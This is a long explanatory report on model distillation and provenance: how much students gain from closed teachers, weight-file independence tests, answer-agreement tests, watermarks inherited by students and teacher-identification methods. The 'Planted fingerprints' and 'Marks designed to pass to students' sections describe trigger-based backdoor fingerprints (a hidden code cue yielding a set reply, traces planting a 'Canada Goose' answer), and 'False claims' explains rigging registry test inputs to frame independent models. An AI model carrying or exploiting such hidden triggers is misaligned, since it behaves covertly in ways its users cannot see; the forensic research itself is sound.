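Developers can reply that too little protection also concentrates the market. If selling a model's answers lets rivals copy it, a developer may keep its best model for its own apps or a few trusted customers, and then nobody else can build on it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert accepts that some companies may do this but doubts that a leading one will, because selling access is so central to the business. So far the leading developers have continued to sell access and to spend heavily on new models. They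 have also kept their lead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

Developers can also make extraction harder without a new right. OpenAI has pressed the government to act, but its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could also address the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

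### What paperwork would cost small developers

Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. In the May post on Interconnects, he worries about legal grey areas and paperwork so burdensome that it ends up "squashing small open source contributors". He gives no figures, and the cost would depend on what the form requires. In an invented example, if a registry entry took $5,000 of staff and legal time, it would add 0.005% to the cost of a $100 million training run but double the cost of a $5,000 fine-tuning project.

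Registering a model's origin also takes more work for honest developers. A developer who used a dozen teacher models and several public datasets has to trace where all of it came from, while a copier can falsely write "none". Many of the copiers that worry Congress are also beyond the reach of US enforcement. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, thinks that even a US ban on illicit distillation would have little effect on behaviour in China.

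A provenance registry has to cover small derivatives, so it can't exempt small models. It would be better to keep the form short and punish only statements that the developer knew were false. Naming a known teacher model on a hosting site takes a few minutes, but paying a lawyer to make sure that an honest mistake won't lead to a fine is expensive.

Fears about regulation have also not come true so far. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, warned in July that government action could leave open models permanently second class. Nearly five months later, Thinking Machines and Amazon had both released stronger open-weight models than any American company had offered before. According to Brand and Lambert, politics helped create the demand, since Amazon's customers worried about depending on China. Lambert still thinks one serious cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model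 could lead to a crackdown.

### How much a student gains

If distillation adds little to a rival model, the case for a new right is weak. Two studies from 2026 measured large gains from distilling closed models, though both used very small student models.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the actions and short reasoning summaries that customers can see from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They tested the trained model on AppWorld, where a model carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real software bugs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models and, for comparison, trained another copy on only the questions and final answers. It tested them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the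 harder MATH.

| Study | Test | Comparison score | Score after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues | AppWorld | 7% (untrained student) | 48% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 3% (untrained student) | 28% |
| *The Distillation Game* | GSM8K | 3% (final answers only) | 52–55% |
| *The Distillation Game* | MATH | 11% (final answers only) | 12–16% |

The GSM8K result probably overstates the benefit of distillation. The Llama model scored under 1% before any training, so low that some of the gain may come from learning how to set out an answer. On MATH, the worked solutions added one to five points.

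Lambert thinks a model's answers are very hard to train on without its reasoning, but Kopiczko and colleagues' student model improved a great deal without it. Even if a developer hides its model's reasoning, others may therefore still be able to extract a good deal from the visible answers.

With summaries of reasoning from an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, the same student reached 35% on AppWorld. On this one test, a model that anyone can download produced a gain of 28 points, about two-thirds of the 41-point gain from the closed model. Only the remaining 13 points can be attributed to extraction.

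For larger models, the best evidence is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a study of how much computing power distillation saves. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen models of several sizes. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that the students needed several times less computing power to reach their scores on a science test, and far less again for mathematics. It tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not by the factor of ten that roughly separates the richest AI companies from their poorer rivals.

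A stronger teacher doesn't always help more. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two teachers that did well on a computing test lowered the student's score when they replaced its original teacher. In *ForkLeft* (2026), however, an 8-billion-parameter student gained an average of 3.2 points from a stronger open-weight teacher and 1.5 from a weaker one. Its students were diffusion models, which write text differently from most chatbots, so the results may not carry over.

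A model can sometimes gain as much from training on its own answers as on another model's. The AI company CTGT trained one model on a Chinese model's answers and another on its own answers. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that the two reached the same score in financial reasoning. A study without such a control can credit the teacher model with gains that come from the extra training.

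Distillation is also only an early step in training a frontier model. Lambert says it mainly gives a model its first examples of how to reason, which helps most in fields new to the developer. The developer then relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. These attempts use most of the computing power at this stage, and another model's answers can't replace them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise calls frontier models' outputs a fantastic start but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

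Opponents of new rights argue both that distillation matters too little to justify a crackdown and that small developers can't do without it. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if distillation helps small models much more than frontier ones, and the evidence leans that way. Still, a company that cuts the computing power it needs several-fold has gained a lot, even if it has plenty of work left to do.

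### What DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges show

Sokhansanj concludes from Anthropic's own figures that nobody yet knows how much mass distillation contributes to a model's strength. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges with Claude, yet its models are among China's strongest. It may have distilled no more than most AI companies do.

The argument assumes that Claude was DeepSeek's main outside teacher. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models, and the think tank SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* treats Anthropic's counts as lower bounds. The argument also assumes that 150,000 exchanges is a small number. Lambert thinks it is small and estimates 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the two larger campaigns. At that rate, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, while Epoch AI says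 about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. But DeepSeek's exchanges may have been much shorter, since some only asked Claude to grade answers.

The agencies are much more certain. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, they call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They assume that a company which collects a great deal of data depends on it and couldn't have reached similar results with open-weight teachers or its own methods. Benchmarks can't confirm the agencies' claim either. SCSP reads an Epoch AI chart as showing that the American lead shrank from about 26 points in 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November, even though the agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024. The lead might have grown further without distillation, and SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

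A controlled experiment could give better evidence. Researchers would train three copies of one strong open-weight base model with the same prompts, computing budget and reinforcement learning. The copies would differ only in whether their first worked examples came from the model itself, an open-weight teacher or Claude. If they score s₁, s₂ and s₃ respectively across a wide range of tests after reinforcement learning, then s₂ − s₁ is the benefit of having an outside teacher, and s₃ − s₂ is what Claude adds beyond a freely available one. A large s₃ − s₂ would support the agencies, and a small one would support Sokhansanj's doubts. Repeating the experiment with 2, 20 and 200 billion tokens from Claude would show whether DeepSeek's smaller campaign could have mattered.

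The experiment would measure what distillation can do, but determining how much it helped the companies would require their training records. The government institute Sokhansanj has in mind for such research is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The center would probably need Anthropic's approval first, because of the company's ban on training competing models.

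## Can it be proved that one model was built from another's weights?

Whichever policy a government chooses, an owner who accuses a rival has to show where the rival's model came from. Cursor left a web address that revealed its model's origin, but if a rival leaves no such clue, the evidence has to come from the model itself.

The strength of that evidence depends on access to the rival's model. If the rival has published its weights, anyone can compare the two files directly, and the result is often close to conclusive. If the rival only sells access, outsiders have to ask both models the same questions and compare the answers, which can justify suspicion but leads to many more mistakes.

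### Comparing weight files

Training starts from random weights, so two developers who train separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they use the same design and data. Training a finished model further usually changes its weights only slightly. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a sample of weights from a heavily rounded copy of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, with the original. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, the copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

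*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this difference into a formal test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, and their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 5 will usually pair with unit 5 and unit 6 with unit 6, whereas the pairs come out in random order if the models are independent. Even 20 units can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so thousands of units won't line up by chance.

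The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were independent. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number a computer normally stores. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. As a check against false alarms, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts, and the test didn't link them.

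Renumbering a copied model's units would defeat this version, so Zhu and colleagues designed another for cases where someone may have tried to disguise the copy. In most current models, each unit has two sets of incoming connections, and a renumbering has to move both together or the model breaks. The new test therefore matches the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It gives no exact p-value, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results were distributed as p-values should be, and it still recognised a derivative after Zhu and colleagues had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works between models of different sizes, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

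These tests show that two models are related, but not how. The result is the same whether Birch copied Alder, Alder copied Birch, or both started from a third model. Two models that began from the same random weights would probably also match, although Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution doesn't count that as descent. A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers counts as independent because it started from its own random weights.

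Cisco's Model Provenance Kit is built for everyday checks. As Cisco describes it, the software first compares the two models' published specifications. Identical specifications can be enough for it to classify them as related, which is hard to square with the Constitution's rule that a shared design isn't descent. In ambiguous cases it goes on to the weights and combines five measurements:

- how the vectors that represent different tokens lie relative to one another
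- how long those vectors are
- the values in the small layers that keep signals within a normal range
- how the size of the weights varies with depth
- a direct comparison of sampled weights

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and the Kit treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It ignores similarities in vocabulary, because developers often reuse a vocabulary without reusing any weights. In Cisco's own trial of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, the Kit got four wrong, all involving drastic changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

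A check no longer takes much computing power. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, built a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes on a laptop. In its main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate the proportions of a merged model, one made by averaging several others. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. But it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

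### Comparing answers

Suppose Birch sells access to a closed model that Alder suspects was derived from Alder's own. Alder can't see Birch's weights, but it can use the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), which relies on light retraining leaving many of a model's behaviours unchanged.

Alder first writes a large number of short, random, unfinished texts. It avoids openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. It then sends each text to both models and records only the first token of each reply. The agreement rate over T prompts is

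μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same token) / T.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models agree quite often too. Alder therefore also measures how often Birch's model agrees with several control models that can't be its parents. Descent is plausible only if Alder's model agrees with Birch's more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain. For each control, with agreement rate μᵢ, a standard test computes

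z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T),

where m is the average of the two rates, and converts z into a p-value.

Each comparison carries a small risk of a false alarm, and the risks add up. Nikolić and colleagues limit the total risk to 5% with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. In the invented example below, T is 1,000 and Alder's model agrees with Birch's on 42% of prompts.

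| Control model | Agreement with Birch's model | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 22% | below 10⁻²¹ | 0.017 |
| B | 30% | about 10⁻⁸ | 0.025 |
| A | 36% | 0.003 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are under their limits, so the test links Birch's model to Alder's. If control A had agreed with Birch's model 41% of the time, its p-value would have been about 0.33 and the test would not have linked the two models.

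Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on over 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real ones (its recall). Using more prompts helped it find real parents but lowered its precision, because it also picked up slight resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set that included medical and coding models. A coding model will agree more with another coding model than with a general chatbot, so an accuser who picks unsuitable controls can make an independently built specialist model look like a copy.

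The results also leave out the hardest cases. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size, and none of the developers was trying to avoid detection. Heavy retraining can mislead such tests even when nobody intends it to. Zhu and colleagues found that the answers of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, resembled Llama 2's less than did those of Amber, a model that another team had trained from scratch. They could easily tell the two apart by comparing weights.

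### When there are several possible parents

A merged model has several parents, and a model at the end of a chain of derived models has several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore look for a set of ancestors instead of a single parent. They measure how far the suspect model's answers are from each candidate's and test whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest. They do this by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the candidates to see how often chance alone produces one that stands out as much. If this rarely happens, they add the closest candidate to the set and repeat the test on the others until none stands out.

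Given enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. In one trial with 50 candidates and two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases, and the average set contained 2.1 models. It also did better than older methods when there was no ancestor to find. Those methods test each candidate separately, so a chance match becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

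The guarantee protects owners better than defendants, because it limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, not the chance of including an innocent model. The method assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally distant from the suspect, which is rarely quite true. A model trained on similar data may be a little closer than the others, and with the 100,000 prompts per model that Qiu and colleagues normally used, a small difference can look significant. The sets stayed small in experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the guarantee does not cover their size.

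Qiu and colleagues also offer defendants a "non-infringement score", the p-value from the first round. It averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for derivatives. A defendant could reasonably cite a high score, but a court should ask how many prompts the test used, since a test with too few will also fail to find a real parent.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

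In August 2026, Cisco and VAIL used both kinds of evidence to test whether the fingerprints of NVIDIA's Nemotron models matched the origins that NVIDIA documents (Chang et al.). Cisco compared weights in a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL compared the raw scores that models compute for a fixed set of inputs, in a catalogue of 1,159. For each Nemotron model, they counted the Qwen models among the 15 most similar in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's.

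| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. Traces of Qwen evidently remained after NVIDIA's further training and a change of name.

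These are averages, though, and a dispute concerns a single model. In VAIL's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for individual Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a share of 30% could come from either group. The NVIDIA group's high average might come from text that Qwen models generated for NVIDIA's training data, but Chang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, which is one reason they don't treat similarity as proof. VAIL's method also requires a model's raw scores, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model that returns only text.

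All four authors work for Cisco or VAIL, which made the tools and would benefit if customers trusted such checks. Their caution about what the results prove counts in their favour, but the study measures how well the tools agree with known origins on average, so it doesn't show how often someone relying on them would accuse the wrong company.

### Searching a large registry

A test that is accurate enough to support a single accusation can be useless for searching a registry. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 parent models and its test wrongly matches an unrelated pair 0.1% of the time. Checking a new model against all 1,000 will produce one false match on average. The last column below assumes that errors are independent.

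| False matches per comparison | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

To keep the chance of a false match at 1% per search, the registry needs a test that gives a false match in only about 0.001% of comparisons. As a rule of thumb, if a test makes no errors on n unrelated pairs, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. The 107 pairs that Bin Adil and Aamir used therefore show only that their tool's error rate is below about 2.8%. They say that their perfect score means "no errors at this scale". Confirming a rate of 0.001% would take around 300,000 unrelated pairs with no errors.

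The independence test avoids this problem because its error rate is derived mathematically rather than estimated from a trial. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ is still negligible after a registry multiplies it by 1,000 or even a billion. But the registry needs the suspect model's weights to run the test.

A match is also stronger evidence when it comes from testing one suspected parent than from searching a whole registry. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new models secretly descend from a registered one, and that the test catches 90% of them with a false-match rate of 0.1%. Searching all 1,000 registered parents will then produce about 0.045 true matches and one false match per new model, so only about 4% of matches will be real. Now suppose Alder has a specific reason to suspect Birch, which makes it 5% likely before any test that Birch's model descends from Alder's. If Alder compares only those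 two models, a match is about 98% likely to be real. Similarly, Nikolić and colleagues found that precision rose to nearly 100% when they tested one suspected parent instead of searching for any parent.

### False claims

A dishonest developer could also try to register a fingerprint that later models will match by accident, and then demand licence fees from those models' owners.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *FIT-Print* how a developer could falsely claim that independent models were copied from its own. In many schemes, a developer registers a set of test inputs along with its model, and the registry later checks whether a suspect model gives similar outputs for those inputs. A dishonest developer can choose inputs so easy that any competent model will answer them correctly and with high confidence, which makes every good model look like a copy. A timestamp doesn't help, since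 the developer registers the inputs before its victims release their models. Shao and colleagues tried this on models that identify dog breeds. Under one existing method, the average distance between the accuser's model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, which was less than the average distance of 0.108 for real copies.

FIT-Print, the method Shao and colleagues propose, requires the developer to commit to a signature in advance, such as a logo reduced to a grid of 256 black and white squares. The developer then adjusts its test inputs until its own model's responses, translated into squares by a fixed rule, reproduce the logo. An accusation succeeds only if the suspect model's responses to the same inputs also reproduce it, with fewer than about 32% of the squares wrong. If an unrelated model's squares were as random as coin tosses, it would pass about once in a billion attempts.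 In the experiments, five older methods that use only a model's outputs wrongly identified between 4% and 40% of independent models as copies. FIT-Print misidentified none and still recognised every copy. It also resisted false claims when Shao and colleagues designed inputs to incriminate independent models.

Most of these tests used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the scheme would work for large language models. A registry could get some of the same protection more simply by choosing the test prompts itself after someone files a challenge, so that the accuser could not prepare them.

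### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also plant a secret in its model before release, as OML 1.0 does. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model over 300 short stories about two invented families. If a suspect model can continue the stories, it has probably inherited them. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give a set reply when a request combines a certain style with a hidden cue, such as computer code that contains a particular variable name. The reply appeared for only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and never in the unrelated models tested.

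The table shows how well these fingerprints survived further training or a merge with another model. IF is an older method that both papers used for comparison.

| Fingerprint | Tested in | After further training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGuard | *KinGuard* | 62–100% | Near 100% |
| DNF | *DNF* | 34–98% | 87–100% in an equal mix; 0–100% if the marked model is a tenth of the mix |
| IF | *KinGuard* | 0–88% | Quickly lost |
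| IF | *DNF* | 100% | Mostly survived |

KinGuard's percentages look better than they are, because they measure how well a model's performance on the secret stories stands out from its performance on other texts, and 50% means not at all. A model that had never seen the stories scored 55%, so 62% shows little sign of the fingerprint. Results also depend heavily on the set-up, since the same general method, IF, failed in most of one team's tests and survived all of the other's. A fingerprint that survives is strong evidence, because an innocent developer has no good explanation for its presence, but a missing fingerprint proves little.

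### Four disputes

In June 2024, the developers of Llama3-V were accused of copying another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, investigators showed that much of Llama3-V was a copy. That September, volunteers compared weights to check claims made about another model, Reflection-70B, which its promoters had presented as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. The comparison did not support those claims.

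Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, with those of Llama 2-70B. They again got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, which confirmed that Miqu derived from Meta's model. Palmyra-Fin-70B has the same design as Llama 2-70B, but the same test gave a p-value of 0.54, which is no evidence that its weights came from Llama.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely certain weights varied in each layer of both models, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. Unrelated models usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party settled the question.

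The score was unusual, but it reduced billions of weights to one number per layer. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that summaries this coarse can often fail to distinguish models' origins. Two teams that choose similar designs and training methods might end up with similar sequences of these numbers without sharing any weights. The independence test for disguised models also works across different designs, so it would have been a better way to examine the accusation.

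### What standard of proof to adopt

In a US civil case, the owner generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If an expert relies on a fingerprint, a federal judge may first consider whether the method has been properly tested and its known error rate. The independence test does well on these criteria, but a score such as 0.927 does poorly unless the expert can also say how often unrelated models with similar designs score that high.

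A registry could set different standards for different steps. After a match from an automatic search, it could only question the company privately, because most such matches may be false. If the company's answers didn't explain the match, a neutral examiner would compare the weights, with the limit on false matches fixed in advance and divided by the number of parents searched. The registry would publish a finding only if this comparison was positive and other evidence showed which model came first. Bin Adil and Aamir, who regard a false accusation as worse than a missed copy, have their tool report only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's. That wording would suit a match that nobody has yet investigated.

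Under Cisco's Constitution, statistical similarity never establishes descent by itself. This rule is sensible when the evidence is that two models give similar answers, or is a score like the one in the Pangu dispute. It is harder to defend when a test of the weights has all but ruled out chance. The accused company should then have to explain how the two models came to be related.

An innocent company can usually show that it didn't build its model from Alder's if it has kept intermediate versions from training. The earliest versions will have nothing in common with Alder's model if training started from random weights, but will resemble it more closely than later versions do if training started from Alder's weights. If the accused model's weights aren't public, similarities between the two models' answers may persuade a court to order an inspection, and the examiner can compare the weights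 without showing either company the other's. A private registry can't compel a company to hand anything over, so it could only record a refusal.

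## Can it be proved that a model was trained on another's outputs?

Comparing weight files doesn't help if Birch trained its own weights on the answers of Alder's closed model, because Birch didn't copy Alder's weights. An investigator has to look for traces of Alder's text in how Birch's model writes. Training leaves such traces, but so much AI-written text now circulates on the web and in public datasets that Birch's model could have picked them up without anyone at Birch querying Alder's model.

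If Alder watermarked its answers, it can sometimes show almost beyond doubt that Birch's model learned from them. Without a watermark, current methods can suggest a likely teacher, but they either identify the wrong one too often or have too short a track record to prove a case. With or without a watermark, the model can't be used to show how Birch got the text, so proving that requires Alder's logs or Birch's own files.

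### What the provider's logs show

The public accusations of 2026 rest largely on logs. Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) that the campaign Anthropic attributed in June to Alibaba-linked operators involved about 28 million responses.

Payment details or network addresses may tie the accounts to a company, but they do not show what the company did with the answers. The requests give some indication. A hundred thousand requests for worked solutions to maths problems suggest that the company was collecting training data, though it may never have used them. Requests to fix bugs in the company's own code look more like ordinary use.

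Logs also record the exact answers the suspect accounts received. If those answers were watermarked, having them makes a test of the student model far more powerful.

### Counting marked words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known text watermark. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary as a "green list", then makes the tokens on it slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

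Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates watermark detection by counting matches in a paragraph where eight words could easily have been different. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in ordinary text. If each word has an even chance of matching, seven or more matches occur by chance 3.5% of the time, so reliable detection requires longer passages.

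Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, asked what happens when someone trains a student on marked text. The student picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens after the same preceding words. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and the student chooses them 52% of the time. A small sample can't reveal such a slight excess, but a large one can:

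| Tokens checked | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 520 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 | below 10⁻³⁵ |

The test is valid only if each token counted is independent evidence. If a stock phrase happens to be green and the student repeats it a thousand times, counting every repetition treats one coincidence as a thousand. The count must also exclude watermarked text that the student copied from the prompt. Without these precautions, a text-only test by Sander and colleagues gave a model that had not been trained on the other model's outputs an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With them, such models scored about 0.5, as they should.

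For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had one version of Llama write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and trained an older version on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. How little marked text they could detect depended on what the investigator had:

| Access to the student | Investigator has the marked answers used in training | Investigator has only similar marked text |
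|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Text only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

The left column shows why the logs matter, though they don't have to be precise. With 5% marked data and access to the weights, the p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰ when only a tenth of the logged answers had been used in training. The text-only test is also practical, since it took roughly 10,000 queries.

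An investigator who has no logs must guess what the student trained on, and a wrong guess can weaken the evidence. One student that had learned from marked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when tested in English, but about 0.008 in the language with the weakest result. Later training also weakens the trace. In one trial, a second round of training, this time on human-written text, raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

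### Watermarks already in use

According to Every, Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide. It did so to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to detect models trained on Claude's outputs. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations* reports that the mark consists only of word choices, without hidden characters or metadata. The mark therefore stays in the text when someone copies it into a training set.

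This watermark came too late to help prove the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February and June. How well the watermark will pass to future student models is unclear, because Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings. One important setting is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. In a text-only test by Sander and colleagues, the evidence weakened as this number rose, with average p-values of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two, and 0.04 for four.

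Developers tightly control their watermark keys and detectors, as Stellman explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026), so the accuser is usually the only one who can run the test. An accuser who tried 1,000 keys on an innocent model would find about one with a p-value below 0.001. A registry could prevent this by having developers deposit a hash of each key before any dispute, which would commit them to that key without revealing it.

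Even a fair test rules out only chance, and the outputs may still have entered the training data without the developer's knowledge. Companies pay people to write example answers for training, and some of these workers use ChatGPT to write them, a problem Sander and colleagues mention. As more providers mark everything their models write, more honest developers will find marked text in their data.

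### Marks designed to pass to students

Researchers have since tested watermarks on reasoning traces, the material distillers most want. In *TextSeal* (2026), three different watermarks passed to student models, but this was the easiest version of the test because the testers had the student's weights and the exact traces it had trained on. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model learned about as much mathematics from watermarked traces as from clean ones, on average across 100 students with different keys. A watermark can therefore provide evidence without making the text less useful to customers, but it doesn't prevent distillers from learning from that text.

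A mark can even reach a student that never sees the teacher's writing. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only graded the student's answers, and a pattern hidden in the grades showed up in both the form of the student's answers and the way it solved problems. This matters because Claude only graded answers in some of the DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic reported.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose marked words that a student is especially likely to absorb. The developer can't know which student a distiller will use, so it runs a small stand-in model. Each token's score then changes in proportion to

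q × (g − L),

where q is the probability the stand-in gives that token, g is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability the stand-in gives to green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets almost nothing. An ordinary watermark would boost both equally and waste much of its effect on words the student is unlikely to use.

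In the most realistic trial, the investigator saw only the student's text and the student differed from the stand-in. The method identified 55% of 100 distilled students and flagged none of 100 clean ones. An ordinary watermark that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about as much identified 24%. However, as Xu and colleagues strengthened the mark, the teacher's score on school arithmetic fell from about 80% to about 40%. They expect developers to use the mark only on suspect accounts, but the distiller may then mix the marked answers with clean ones, which weakens the signal.

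A watermark that is hard to notice may also fail to pass to student models, which are trained on the marked model's outputs. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, reports that students inherited no detectable trace of a mark designed to leave no regular pattern. Detection scored 0.50 and 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A cruder, repetitive mark scored between 0.74 and 0.87, presumably because students could learn it.

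A developer can also plant an arbitrary fact in its model's outputs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes traces that teach a student to answer "Canada Goose" when someone asks who its teacher is. For most of the planted facts and students tested, five questions were enough to tell whether a student had trained on the marked traces. Such an answer would be hard to explain any other way, unless the marked traces had already spread to public datasets.

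### Identifying the teacher without a watermark

Most of the answers distillers have collected so far carry no disclosed watermark. Without one, investigators have to compare the student model's behaviour with that of possible teachers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025), an early attempt, compared grammatical patterns, such as how often a model writes an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, and identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs only the student's weights, but the paper's experiments concern image models.

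Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text. Prediction alone is misleading, because some models write text that any other model finds easy to predict. Their method, DistillDetect, therefore compares the student with an earlier version of itself:

score = (earlier version's error) − (student's error).

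Suppose the student's error on candidate A's text fell from 1.3 to 0.9, while its error on candidate B's text fell only from 0.65 to 0.60. The student still predicts B's text better, but A is more likely to be the teacher because the error on its text fell much more.

The method identified the correct teacher for all 19 student models that Rawat and colleagues had trained, choosing each time from four candidates that included the real teacher. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have been trained on its outputs. The signal appeared after a student had trained on only 32 examples.

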